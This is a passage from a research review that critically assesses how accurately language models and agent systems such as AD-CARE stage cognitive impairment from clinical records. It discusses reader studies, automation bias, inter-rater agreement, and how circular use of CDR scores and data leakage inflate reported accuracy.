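A program could score a kappa of 0.95 while missing every MCI patient, because so few of the patients had MCI. Suppose it staged every normal and demented patient correctly but called all 62 MCI patients normal. Its total penalty would be 62, compared with about 1,293 for random answers, so its weighted kappa would be 1 − 62 ÷ 1,293, or 0.95. Leng and colleagues report that GPT-4o performed worse on MCI than on the other stages. The physicians were also least sure about MCI, with average confidence of 2.5, compared with 3.2 for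 normal cognition and 3.6 for dementia.

GPT-4o probably achieved much of this result by finding diagnoses already recorded in the notes. Leng and colleagues don't describe removing them, and many patients with a dementia code would have had the word "dementia" in three years of records. The physicians who set the reference labels had read the same records without examining the patients. The kappa therefore measures how well GPT-4o reproduces an expert's chart review. Reproducing that review is valuable for research but easier than diagnosing a new patient.

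Even so, the system found patients whom a search of the coded fields alone would have missed. Of the 260 patients it correctly identified as impaired, 58 had no dementia-related diagnosis code. Some of them may have had MCI, for which a dementia code would be wrong, and others may have had a diagnosis in the text that nobody had coded.

A hybrid version of the system helps to separate the effect of GPT-4o reading the notes from the effect of it choosing the stage. Leng and colleagues measured how well each version ranked patients by severity, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. An older model called DementiaBERT, combined with XGBoost, scored 0.85 when it received sentences selected by keyword. The hybrid, which gave the same combination GPT-4o's summaries instead, scored 0.89. When GPT-4o also chose the stage, the score was 0.93.

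Better reading and better staging therefore contributed about equally to the gain. The contribution from staging is less certain, because XGBoost ran with its default settings and trained on only about 56 MCI patients in each round. A tuned classifier might have narrowed the gap.

GPT-4o made its staging errors after it had found the relevant facts. It often relied on whether an MMSE or MoCA score fell in the range for MCI or dementia, without weighing the score against the rest of the record. It also sometimes overestimated impairment because one ability, such as decision-making, was affected, or underestimated it because the patient was still independent in one daily activity.

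The model's confidence was only a rough guide to which patients needed a second look. After the researchers converted it to the physicians' four-point scale, its agreement with the physicians' confidence had a weighted kappa of 0.25. Confidence based on the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to the words of its answer agreed less well, with a kappa of 0.17.

### Rating patients without a recorded CDR

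In a second experiment, Leng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the global Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) of 769 memory clinic patients. They gave it each patient's latest visit note, but deleted every sentence that mentioned the CDR to make it harder to read the answer from the note. The patients' clinicians had recorded the true ratings in a research registry. Only 38 patients had a rating of 0 (unimpaired), so the experiment mainly tested whether GPT-4o could grade severity among people who were already impaired.

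In the first of three prompts, the researchers asked for observations on each of the six CDR areas, followed by a rating. This prompt reached a weighted kappa of 0.79. In the second, they added the three passages from the official CDR instructions most similar to the note, which raised kappa only to 0.80. GPT-4o could already answer questions about those instructions, so the passages probably gave it little new information.

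The third prompt reached 0.83. In it, Leng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for explicit information on each area, count the areas that the note documented, and rate its confidence as low, medium or high. A note that covers memory and orientation but omits hobbies and personal care would have a count of two, which signals to the model that any rating of the other areas is a guess. Leng and colleagues introduced the count and the confidence rating at the same time, so we can't tell from their results which one helped.

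| GPT-4o's confidence | Patients | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 149 | 0.56 |
| High | 618 | 0.84 |

The low-confidence group had only two patients, too few to draw a conclusion from. The difference between medium and high confidence is more useful, because a clinic could ask a specialist to check the 149 patients in the medium group. But GPT-4o's confidence was high for 80% of patients, and keeping only those patients raised kappa by 0.01, so many of the errors must be among its high-confidence answers.

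With five categories and this mix of patients, a model could place roughly 300 of the 769 patients one category too high or too low and still reach a weighted kappa of 0.83. GPT-4o tended to rate patients as more impaired than their clinicians had.

A memory specialist on the team reviewed the mismatches and found that some clinicians had rated patients by overall impression instead of by the official algorithm. For example, a clinician might give a patient with apparent mild dementia a 1 when the algorithm gives 0.5. This can explain why GPT-4o disagreed with clinicians, but in that example a model following the algorithm would rate the patient lower than the clinician did, not higher. The specialist also found that GPT-4o relied on the patient's history and missed examination findings, such as poor orientation.

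This experiment is the strongest evidence that a general model can grade severity from a description. But it isn't a pure test of staging, because deleting sentences about the CDR leaves in phrases such as "moderate dementia", which reveal the rating. A cleaner test would also remove diagnoses, severity labels and dementia drugs, and compare GPT-4o with a clinician who had read the same edited note.

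### Step-by-step reasoning with small models

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Large Language Models for Clinical Alzheimer’s Disease Assessment* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small open models could assign the CDR if they reasoned step by step. It used 698 patient records, each with a description of the patient's complaints and a clinician's assessment. The patients had ratings of 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, so none had normal cognition.

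The system runs a fine-tuned model four times on the description of complaints, with a different random seed each time. Each run assesses the six CDR areas and proposes a rating. The model then merges the four assessments into one account and bases the final rating on that account rather than on an average of the four proposals. It has only two ratings to choose from at every step, because the researchers split the problem into four two-way choices.

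The table compares this system with asking the same type of model, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, a single direct question. The constant-answer column gives the accuracy of always naming the more common rating, which follows from the number of patients in each comparison.

| Ratings compared | Patients | Constant answer, accuracy | Direct question, accuracy | Step-by-step, accuracy | Direct question, F1 | Step-by-step, F1 |
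|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1 | 429 | 61% | 58% | 61% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 or 2 | 340 | 51% | 54% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 or 3 | 263 | 63% | 47% | 54% | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 1 or 3 | 358 | 73% | 44% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that F1 improved by "up to" 15%. This refers to the rise of 15 percentage points in the first row, from 0.39 to 0.54. Accuracy in the same row rose by only three points, which is two or three patients in a test set of about 86. The AUC was 0.56, close to guessing. F1 probably rose more than accuracy because the direct question led the model to give nearly everyone the same rating, which lowers F1 sharply.

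If the test sets had the same mix of patients as the full data, the step-by-step system never clearly beat giving every patient the same answer. It was right only 54% of the time when choosing between very mild and severe dementia. That choice looks easy in the records the researchers print. One patient with a CDR of 3 couldn't recognise relatives and depended completely on others for care, while one with a CDR of 0.5 could still manage home affairs.

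The experiment also can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The model that was asked directly had not been fine-tuned, while the step-by-step system used fine-tuned models and several runs, so any of these changes could have caused the gain. The published results include no conventional classifier. For one small model, the AUC between ratings of 0.5 and 3 was undefined, which happens when every patient in the calculation has the same true rating. The system discards badly formatted answers, which may have left very few patients.

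GPT-4o did much better on the memory clinic notes, but it is far larger, and those notes contained specialists' examination findings as well as complaints. Nobody has given both models the same notes, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the notes.

### Stages that nobody wrote down

Shao and colleagues tried to infer the stage from symptoms alone. Gemma 3 searched discharge notes for a fixed list of symptoms, and a simple clustering program then grouped patients with similar symptoms without using their diagnoses. The patients came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive care admissions, and the researchers took each patient's stage from billing codes.

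The symptoms separated normal from impaired patients better than they separated MCI from dementia. Gemma 3 reported problems with judgement in 61% of notes from normal patients, 95% from patients with MCI and 97% from patients with dementia. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best grouping into normal and impaired scored 0.29, and the best grouping into three stages scored 0.17.

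Gemma 3 also seems to have found symptoms that weren't there. It reported missed appointments in 80% of the notes from cognitively normal people, perhaps because discharge notes usually list follow-up appointments. Three people checked a sample of 20 notes for other items on the list and found similar errors. The model had counted a family history of any disease as a family history of dementia, and shrinkage of any organ as shrinkage of the brain.

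The absence of a symptom can also mislead. Gemma 3 found driving problems in 22% of notes from normal patients but 11% of notes from patients with dementia, probably because most people with dementia had stopped driving. A model that counts symptoms would treat the absence of driving problems as a good sign.

The nference researchers also had few recorded scores for their group of 713 patients, who had started the diabetes drug semaglutide after an Alzheimer's diagnosis, so they used a language model to grade severity from descriptions of memory, language, daily activities and dependence on carers. The notes of nearly half the patients contained too little evidence to judge whether they had declined. For the others, the researchers' main check was that the method more often gave minimal severity to people without Alzheimer's disease. That check can't show whether the model distinguishes MCI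 from mild dementia, and the researchers call for a comparison with standard test scores.

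## The view that a model should use tools and advise a clinician

A memory clinic may have a patient's brain scan, test scores, genetic result and letters from other doctors. Some researchers would divide the work of interpreting them. Dedicated programs would take the measurements, such as the volume of the hippocampus. A language model would combine these with the test scores and propose a stage, and a clinician would make the diagnosis.

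The case for dedicated programs is that a language model can't reliably measure a three-dimensional scan and may make mistakes in a long calculation, such as a genetic risk score. Software for both jobs already exists. The language model's role is to interpret conflicting findings, such as a small hippocampus and abnormal amyloid in a 75-year-old woman who does well on every memory test. The clinician can then find out what isn't in the records, for instance by asking her daughter who pays the bills.

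This approach works only if the language model combines the findings better than a logistic regression would with the same numbers. Clinicians also have to notice when the model's advice is wrong, because otherwise the software is making the decision.

### How AD-CARE handles a patient

AD-CARE, the system that Hou and colleagues published in March 2026, is an agent, which means that a language model chooses other programs and runs them. Suppose the 71-year-old man from the earlier example, with an MMSE of 27, a MoCA of 22 and no spinal fluid results, has also had an MRI scan. AD-CARE would process his case in four steps:

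1. A language model called the planner works out what the doctor wants to know and which data are available.
2. The planner chooses from six tools, using a written description of what each one needs and returns. Four of them measure the hippocampus, the grey matter, the white matter and the whole brain. A fifth calculates genetic risk, so the planner would leave it out for this man, who has no genetic data. The sixth predicts what his scan will look like 6 to 18 months later.
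3. The tools run, and a second language model, the aggregator, checks that each result is plausible. If the hippocampus came back with a volume of zero, the planner would run that tool again, up to a set limit.
4. The aggregator combines the results with the man's test scores, diagnostic guidelines and some example cases. It writes a report with a stage, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and a note on how it settled any conflicts.

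None of the six tools assigns a stage or interprets a cognitive test. The language model still has to interpret a MoCA score of 22 itself, as it would with a simple prompt, but it can also use brain measurements, guidelines and examples.

AD-CARE uses whatever data a record contains and doesn't estimate missing values. Hou and colleagues write that its accuracy was stable even with MRI alone or cognitive scores alone, but their main results give no figures for this. Every case in their tests had an MRI scan taken within three months of the diagnosis, so the overall results don't show how well AD-CARE would perform in a clinic without a scanner. Ignoring gaps can also waste information, because values in real records aren't missing at random. *Dementia-Agents* (2026), a similar system, turns each record into text that preserves the signs of missing data.

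### Results in six cohorts

Hou and colleagues tested AD-CARE on 10,303 cases from four research cohorts and two Chinese hospitals. It gave the right stage in 84.9% of them. The table compares its accuracy in each cohort with that of always naming the cohort's most common stage. (The NACC figure follows from the overall accuracy and the other five.)

| Cohort | Cases | Constant answer | AD-CARE |
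|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 5,195 | 45% | 80.4% |
| NACC | 1,972 | 63% | about 85% |
| OASIS | 822 | 86% | 98.8% |
| AIBL | 1,635 | 73% | 90.9% |
| Xuanwu Hospital, Beijing | 469 | 58% | 87.4% |
| Third Affiliated Hospital, Sun Yat-sen University | 210 | 75% | 85.7% |

AD-CARE had its lowest accuracy on ADNI, but its accuracy there was 36 points higher than giving every patient the same diagnosis would achieve, its largest gain on any cohort. OASIS was the easiest cohort because it had only normal people and people with dementia, and no MCI patients. Without OASIS, overall accuracy would be 83.7%. At the Sun Yat-sen hospital, where three-quarters of the patients had dementia, AD-CARE was only about 10 points better than a constant diagnosis, and its macro-F1 of 0.77 suggests that it did worse on the few patients who were normal or had MCI.

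Hou and colleagues report that AD-CARE's accuracy was 4.2% to 13.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of standalone language models, which puts the standalone models between about 75% and 81% overall. AD-CARE also generally had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial groups and between age groups. The 95% confidence interval for its overall accuracy, 84.2% to 85.6%, is too narrow because the researchers counted several visits by the same person as independent cases.

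It isn't clear whether AD-CARE received the CDR. The inputs included "functional assessments", which could mean the CDR, the Functional Activities Questionnaire or both. This matters most for OASIS, where every normal person had a global CDR of 0 and the figures for the people with dementia are consistent with all of them scoring 0.5 or 1. If so, classifying anyone with a score above 0 as having dementia would be correct for everyone, and a model given the CDR should reach close to 100% accuracy.

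Other results suggest that AD-CARE didn't depend on the CDR. Its 80.4% on ADNI is well below the 94% that Hashmi's classifier reached with the CDR among its inputs. The Sun Yat-sen hospital has no CDR scores listed, so AD-CARE must have reached 85.7% there using other information.

### Where the improvement comes from

Hou and colleagues ran AD-CARE with eight language models on the ADNI cases and compared each version's accuracy with that of the same model working alone. They report both accuracies in the text for four of the models.

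| Model | Alone | In AD-CARE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 68.64% | 78.73% | 10.09 |
| GPT-4o | 69.74% | 80.40% | 10.66 |
| Qwen-max | 73.05% | 79.94% | 6.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.21% | 79.50% | 2.29 |

All eight ended up between 78.7% and 80.4%. A hospital could therefore use a cheap model without losing much.

GPT-5-mini, the strongest model on its own, gained the least from AD-CARE, which helped it classify about 119 more of 5,195 cases correctly. A larger or newer model might already reach 80% accuracy alone. AD-CARE would then add little to its accuracy on ADNI, though it would still produce a structured report.

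The comparison doesn't show which part of AD-CARE helped, because the full system added brain measurements, guidelines and example cases together. The brain measurements probably contributed least, since in Gidwani and colleagues' experiments a simple classifier using only clinical data did as well as their system with scans. The examples may have helped more, as examples did for ChatGPT in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. If guidelines and examples account for most of the gain, a clinic could get it by pasting them into an ordinary prompt. Testing AD-CARE with its tools switched off would show whether they do.

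Hou and colleagues don't say in their main text where the example cases came from. If the examples came from ADNI, they would teach the model ADNI's own cut-offs, and the ADNI result would be a poor guide to performance at a hospital with no solved cases of its own.

*ADAgent* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier agent in which GPT-4o did little except coordinate. Five neural networks each estimated the probability of the three stages from a patient's MRI and PET scans, and GPT-4o weighed their answers. The agent was 64.4% accurate, compared with 61.7% for the best single network, and results varied by about 1.4 points between runs. With MRI alone, the gain was under one point. In the paper's example, four networks gave Alzheimer's disease a probability of at least 85% and the fifth rated normal cognition most likely. GPT-4o chose Alzheimer's disease, as a majority vote would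 have done.

### Five doctors and 100 cases

Hou and colleagues tested whether AD-CARE's advice helps doctors. Two neurologists and three radiologists staged the same 100 cases, chosen at random from ADNI, in two sessions. In the first, they had each patient's MRI scan, personal details, cognitive scores, laboratory results and functional assessments. In the second, they also had AD-CARE's report, and could accept, change or reject its stage.

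| Doctor | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AD-CARE | F1 alone | F1 with AD-CARE | Times faster (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior neurologist | 69% | 79% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 3.4 |
| Senior neurologist | 77% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.81 | 5.1 |
| Junior radiologist | 69% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 1.9 |
| Intermediate radiologist | 71% | 81% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| Senior radiologist | 76% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 2.0 |

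With AD-CARE, all five doctors became more accurate, by 9 points on average, and the median time per case fell from 59 to 23 seconds. The two junior doctors using it scored higher than either senior doctor had alone.

However, every doctor did the unaided session first and the aided session later the same day. The researchers shuffled the cases but set no washout period, a gap long enough for doctors to forget the cases. Doctors would probably be faster the second time they saw a record even without help, and might correct some of their own mistakes. The study can't separate this practice effect from the effect of the advice. The researchers could have separated the two by starting half the doctors with the aided session and leaving several weeks between sessions.

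The unaided scores also understate how well doctors stage patients in practice. The doctors in the study spent about a minute on each case and couldn't speak to the patient or a relative. Three were radiologists, whose usual work is reading scans. The paper's contributions list credits three of its clinician authors with completing the reader study, so some readers may have helped create the system they were testing.

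### Whether the doctors improved on the advice

If AD-CARE was more accurate than the doctors, they could have raised their scores by accepting everything it proposed. Hou and colleagues don't report AD-CARE's own accuracy on the 100 cases. With GPT-4o, its accuracy on all of ADNI was 80.4%, so on 100 random cases it would usually fall between about 73% and 88%. The aided doctors scored between 79% and 85%, which is within that range.

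The five doctors can't all have copied AD-CARE's reports, because they would then have had the same score, and their scores all differ. At least four of them must have overruled it at least once. Whether they were right to do so depends on AD-CARE's own score, which is missing. If it staged 80 of the cases correctly, the senior radiologist got five more right by overruling it, but if it staged 86 correctly, every doctor would have done better by accepting all its answers.

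Total accuracy also hides what happened when the advice was wrong. Suppose AD-CARE was right about 80 cases, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the junior neurologist, who was right about 69 alone. The cases would divide roughly like this:

| | AD-CARE right | AD-CARE wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist right alone | 55 | 14 |
| Neurologist wrong alone | 25 | 6 |

A neurologist who accepted every proposal would correct 25 mistakes, abandon 14 correct diagnoses and finish with 80 correct. One who kept all 69 correct diagnoses and accepted only 10 of the 25 corrections would finish with 79, the junior neurologist's actual score. The published results would look about equally good for both, but the first would have misdiagnosed 14 patients because of the software. Hou and colleagues could count the corrected and abandoned diagnoses for each doctor from the answers they already have.

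The time savings are a reason to suspect automation bias, which is following a computer's advice when one's own judgement was better. The senior neurologist worked five times as fast with AD-CARE, and may have read the report's conclusion and skipped the patient's data, or may only have remembered the cases.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* (Byeon, 2026) describes a study in which two neuroradiologists read MRI scans with and without a conventional classifier. With its help, their kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.56, but they still did worse than the classifier alone.

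Clinicians who rely too much on the same system would all make its mistakes, and this would do more harm than the same number of mistakes made by clinicians working without it. If a family doctor and a neurologist both follow AD-CARE, the neurologist can't catch its errors when giving a second opinion.

A clinic could reduce the risk by having doctors record the stage they would assign before they see the report. AD-CARE also lists evidence against its conclusion, which might help. Its confidence level might help too if it is well calibrated, but Hou and colleagues report only accuracy, F1, sensitivity and specificity, not calibration. A future study could include some reports known to be wrong and count how often doctors accept them.

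### Other comparisons with doctors

In an early comparison of GPT-4 with doctors, *Limitations of GPT‐4 in analyzing real‐life medical notes related to cognitive impairment*, Shea and Ma (2023) gave the model the medical histories of ten patients, nine of them from a memory clinic in Hong Kong. GPT-4's first diagnosis was correct for three patients, and the treating clinician's was correct for nine. GPT-4's total rises to seven if one also counts cases where the alternatives or tests it suggested would have led to the right answer.

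The task was to find the cause of the impairment, not its stage, and Shea and Ma deliberately included rare conditions. GPT-4 recognised the patient with typical Alzheimer's disease. It missed a family history of strokes at a young age in a patient with an inherited disease of the blood vessels. For a patient whose memory problems came from sleep apnoea, it answered "amnesic MCI", which might well be the right stage but isn't a cause.

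The clinician had also met the patients, while GPT-4 had only the notes. Because the test included only ten patients, GPT-4's true accuracy could plausibly be from 11% to 60%, rather than the 30% observed. Shea and Ma recommended repeating the test with newer versions, and their result is weak evidence about models released more than three years later.

Byeon reviewed 71 studies of AI for detecting MCI, most of which used conventional classifiers or neural networks, and found only eight that compared the software with doctors. In one of the eight, GPT-4 judged whether people had MCI from samples of their language. It was right for 81% of 174 participants, while three junior neurologists were right for 41% to 49%. If there were only two possible answers, as the reported sensitivity and specificity suggest, the neurologists would have done better by giving everyone the more common answer, which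 would have been right for at least half the participants. Neurologists don't normally diagnose MCI from a language sample alone, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would outperform them in a clinic.

Another study compared a neural network with two family doctors, a neurologist and a geriatrician. The network used the MMSE, a questionnaire on daily function, a depression scale and personal details. It detected 90% of people with MCI, while the doctors together detected 47%. But the doctors correctly identified 91% of the healthy people, compared with 85% for the network. The doctors may therefore have missed more cases partly because they required stronger evidence before diagnosing MCI.

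In the most encouraging study of doctors working with a model in Byeon's review, neurologists' AUC rose by about 26% when they had help from a neural network trained on scans and clinical data. None of the eight comparisons in the review tested what supporters of AD-CARE propose, which is for a doctor to stage a new patient in clinic with a language model's advice.

### How often doctors agree with each other

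When two specialists disagree about a patient's stage, a model can agree with at most one of them. The rate at which specialists agree is therefore a rough upper limit on how well we can expect a model to do.

Alkhodair, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *High inter-rater reliability in consensus diagnoses and overall assessment*, measured diagnostic agreement in a study of Asian Americans and Canadians. Two outside experts reviewed the diagnoses of 42 people from seven sites. Agreement was 88%, with a kappa of 0.84 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.97). The experts saw each site's diagnosis and the patient's CDR before recording whether they agreed, which probably made agreement more likely. A doctor reading AD-CARE's report is in a similar position.

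In *Incidence of dementia among individuals 70 years and older in Norway*, experts independently classified 55 people as normal, having MCI, having dementia or impossible to classify. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.67 overall and 0.75 for dementia alone. The cases were chosen to be complicated, so agreement on ordinary patients should be higher. However, in the study of consensus diagnosis mentioned earlier, individual raters agreed with the panel's final decision less well than these experts agreed with each other, especially on MCI.

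As noted earlier, two CDR ratings of the same people agreed with a kappa of 0.80. A model that infers the global CDR from a patient's notes is therefore unlikely to agree with a clinician's rating much better than that, unless the notes reveal the rating or agreement is measured with a weighted kappa, which tends to be higher.

AD-CARE's 80.4% accuracy on ADNI corresponds to a kappa of about 0.69, if it assigned each stage about as often as the reference diagnosis did. That is similar to the Norwegian experts' agreement, but AD-CARE's cases were not selected for difficulty.

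A model can exceed this ceiling because a panel's diagnosis is usually more consistent than one doctor's. It can also do so if its inputs include the CDR and the study used the CDR to define the stages.

### Other ways to divide the work

In AD-CARE, a language model makes the final judgement before the doctor sees the case. *Dementia-Agents* calculates that judgement instead. Five fine-tuned models each make a prediction from one area of the patient's record, and a coordinator combines their probabilities. On 1,066 patients from two cognitive neurology services, the system outperformed earlier medical agents and single models that received all the data at once. These patients had various kinds of dementia, while Hou and colleagues included only normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's dementia. *Cerebra* (2026), another multi-part system for clinicians, identifies levels of cognitive impairment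 and predicts who will develop dementia.

Good results don't always require measurement tools. The review *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease* lists a system in which GPT-4 agents with different roles look up reference material and criticise each other's conclusions. The system staged ADNI patients with an F1 of 0.88. This score can't be compared directly with AD-CARE's accuracy because the two systems weren't tested on the same patients and inputs.

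*DiAbot* (Alshamlan, 2026) limits the language model to the interview. GPT-4o asks the patient about the six areas of the CDR, follows up vague answers and scores each area. A decision tree then computes the global CDR from those scores. Alshamlan argues that only a language model can hold the conversation, but that the global rating follows from the six scores by a fixed rule, so using a language model for that step could only add errors.

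The decision tree was 99.86% accurate on 3,987 ADNI records, but this figure measures only how well it reproduces the CDR's published scoring rule from scores that trained clinicians had already assigned. A program that applied the rule directly would get every case right, and Alshamlan plans to compare the tree with such a program.

The interview is the hard part, and there is little evidence on how well models handle it. Alshamlan wrote 80 patient conversations and then judged GPT-4o's scores for them. In 76 conversations, all six scores matched Alshamlan's own. Most of the disagreements were about home life and hobbies, at the boundary between questionable and mild impairment. As in the earlier CDR example, a half-point difference there can change the stage.

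Alshamlan hasn't yet tested the whole system, from a real patient's answers to a final stage. DiAbot also interviews only the patient, although the CDR requires a second person's account. A man who has forgotten that his daughter took over the bills may tell the chatbot that he manages them himself, and the decision tree could not detect the mistake.

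## Whether reported accuracy is inflated

Alshamlan's decision tree was almost perfect because it only had to reproduce a published rule. Xu and Costen argue that classifiers tested on ADNI partly do the same with the diagnosis itself. The charge has three premises:

1. Clinicians in ADNI and similar cohorts decide a participant's stage partly from the CDR and the MMSE.
2. Many researchers give those same scores to the model.
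3. A model can then match the diagnosis by learning how the clinicians turned scores into stages.

If all three hold, high accuracy may show only that the model has recovered the study's own rule. Researchers call this problem circularity.

### ADNI's enrolment criteria and a one-line rule

The first premise is a matter of record. ADNI's protocol for its second phase admits people as cognitively normal only if they have a CDR of 0, an MMSE of 24 to 30 and a normal score for recalling a story after a delay. *The relationship between complement factor C3, APOE ε4, amyloid and tau*, a study of ADNI participants, describes similar cut-offs for the other two groups, along with the judgement that a clinician had to make. The criteria have varied slightly between phases, but they look roughly like this:

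| | Normal | MCI | Alzheimer's dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global CDR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |
| MMSE | 24–30 | 24–30 | 20–24, with exceptions for people with little schooling |
| Delayed story recall, 16 or more years of schooling | 9 or more | 8 or less | 8 or less |
| Clinician's judgement | No significant impairment | Daily function too well preserved for dementia | Probable Alzheimer's disease |

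Under these criteria, a simple rule can stage most new participants. It answers "normal" if the global CDR is 0, "MCI" if it is 0.5 and "dementia" if it is 1 or more. Suppose 40 of 100 new participants are normal, 40 have MCI and 20 have dementia, and half of those with dementia have a CDR of 0.5. The rule would misclassify only those ten, so its accuracy would be 90%. Changing "MCI" to "dementia" when the MMSE is below 24 would correct nearly all of the ten without misclassifying anyone with MCI, because nobody enters ADNI's MCI group with an MMSE that low.

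Alshamlan cites a study in which two simple rule-learning programs, given only CDR scores and personal details from ADNI, were right 89% to 90% of the time. *Validity of the two different scoring methods of the Clinical Dementia Rating*, a Peruvian study, found that the global CDR alone separated people with MCI from healthy controls with 99.7% accuracy, and people with Alzheimer's disease from controls with 99.9%. Two specialists rarely agree that well, so the Peruvian diagnoses were probably not independent of the CDR.

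The rule should do worse at follow-up visits, where clinicians diagnose participants again without having to apply the entry cut-offs. However, *Cerebellar aging is spatially heterogeneous and supports cognitive resilience in later life* reports that ADNI's clinicians still consider the MoCA and the CDR, among other things, before reaching a diagnosis by consensus.

Other cohorts also use cognitive scores to assign diagnostic labels. *Sex differences in the association between episodic memory residual reserve index* describes a cohort in which normal participants needed a CDR of 0 and an MMSE of at least 26. The panel that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease there did not see the participants' PET scans, which guards against inflated accuracy when testing PET but not when testing cognitive scores. Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for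 Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* that the CDR defines the label in OASIS-2.

The second premise holds for many studies but not all. Nguyen and colleagues gave ChatGPT the MMSE, the delayed story recall score and the CDR sum of boxes, which together cover every test in ADNI's entry criteria. In *An explainable machine learning approach for Alzheimer's disease classification*, a program chose the 24 most useful inputs for a classifier, seven of which came from the CDR. But Kearney and colleagues removed the cognitive scores before testing TAP-GPT, and the sample records from the Beijing hospital contained no CDR.

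### Accuracy with and without the scores

Researchers can test the third premise by removing the suspect scores and retraining the model. In Xu and Costen's experiment on ADNI, the three clinical scores accounted for 78% of a random forest's total feature importance, with the sum of boxes alone accounting for 42%. Kannenieks, Priede and colleagues (2026), in *Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Classification*, ran a similar test with XGBoost on the much larger NACC dataset. *FastSurfer-Based Brain Morphometry and Machine-Learning Classification Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* started from brain measurements, personal details and genetics, and tested the effect of the MMSE alone.

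| Study | Scores removed | Measure | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Costen | CDR sum of boxes, MMSE, FAQ | Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 57.5% |
| Xu and Costen | CDR sum of boxes, MMSE, FAQ | MCI recall | 73.0% | 19.8% |
| Kannenieks and colleagues | CDR, MMSE, MoCA, some clinician ratings | Balanced accuracy | 90.1% | 72.6% |
| Kannenieks and colleagues | CDR, MMSE, MoCA, some clinician ratings | MCI recall | 86.3% | 57.3% |
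| *FastSurfer-Based Brain Morphometry* | MMSE | Macro-F1 | 0.705 | 0.531 |

The text of the paper by Kannenieks and colleagues gives a much smaller drop, to a balanced accuracy of 86.2% and an overall accuracy of 89.3%. Those figures conflict with the paper's recalls for each stage without the scores, which are 78.0%, 57.3% and 82.6%. Averaging them gives a balanced accuracy of 72.6%, and weighting them by the number of people in each stage gives an overall accuracy of about 75.5%. The same weighting for the full model gives 91.5%, exactly as reported, so the recalls are probably right and the text wrong.

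Even 75.5% may be too high. When Kannenieks and colleagues retrained a four-category version without the scores, its most important input was how the symptoms had begun, which a clinician presumably records only for someone who has symptoms. The second most important was the clinician's opinion of whether the person's cognition was impaired.

There is less evidence on language models. MEMOIR-VLM lost little accuracy without the sum of boxes. *Dementia-R1* predicts later dementia rather than the current stage. When the researchers removed one score at a time, its F1 stayed between 0.74 and 0.77 and was lowest without the sum of boxes. Neither result rules out circularity, because both models still had the other scores.

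A large drop in accuracy when the CDR is removed doesn't prove that the original accuracy was all circular. The CDR records how a person copes at home, which any doctor would want to know before choosing a stage, so a model without this information would do badly even if the reference diagnosis came from doctors who had never seen the CDR. To measure circularity alone, researchers would need one clinician to rate the CDR for the model and another to diagnose the same patients without seeing the rating. The difference between the model's accuracy on that diagnosis and on the usual one would show how much circularity had added.

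Inputs that play no part in the clinical diagnosis can still separate healthy people from those with dementia. Otapo and colleagues excluded the CDR, the MMSE and all other cognitive and functional tests from the diagnostic part of their system, which reached an AUC of 0.935 on a two-way task that mostly compared these two groups. Xu and Costen used blood proteins, genetics and personal details, and reached an AUC of 0.92 for normal cognition against dementia, but 0.76 for MCI against dementia and 0.70 for normal cognition against MCI. Inflation from circular scores is therefore likely to be worst for MCI, where the other evidence is weakest.

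### Which claims survive

Researchers who use the scores can reasonably reply that doctors use them too. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) accepts that cognitive scores are legitimate clinical inputs and that a system in a clinic might well use them. ADNI's clinicians also add their own judgement to the cut-offs, so a model that matches their diagnoses has learned more than the cut-offs.

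Recovering a stage from recorded scores is also useful. A hospital with 20,000 old records that have test scores but no coded stage might recover the stages to find patients for a trial. It could also look for records whose scores don't match the coded stage, since one of them may have been mistyped.

The reply is therefore enough to defend the claim that a model can turn recorded scores into the stage that a study's clinicians would assign, but not the claim that the model could replace those clinicians, because a clinician has to produce the CDR first. The health worker whom Nguyen and colleagues imagine, with no specialist nearby, would often have no CDR to enter.

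This problem also undermines claims about scans and biomarkers. If a system receives an MRI scan together with the CDR, its accuracy is weak evidence that the scan is useful. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning* makes this point about its own field, and notes that an earlier imaging study gave its model a medical history that included the participant's diagnosis at enrolment.

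Circular inputs make a poor result more telling, since they make the task easier. Zero-shot ChatGPT had these scores and still averaged only 55%.

### Test cases that reach the model

Accuracy can also be inflated by data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model while researchers are training or choosing it. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019), a review of brain-scan classifiers, sorts leakage into four types:

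- a wrong split, which can put the same person in both the training set and the test set
- no independent test set
- a late split, in which researchers select features or make altered copies of the data before dividing it
- biased transfer learning, in which a model starts from an earlier one that has already learned from some of the test cases

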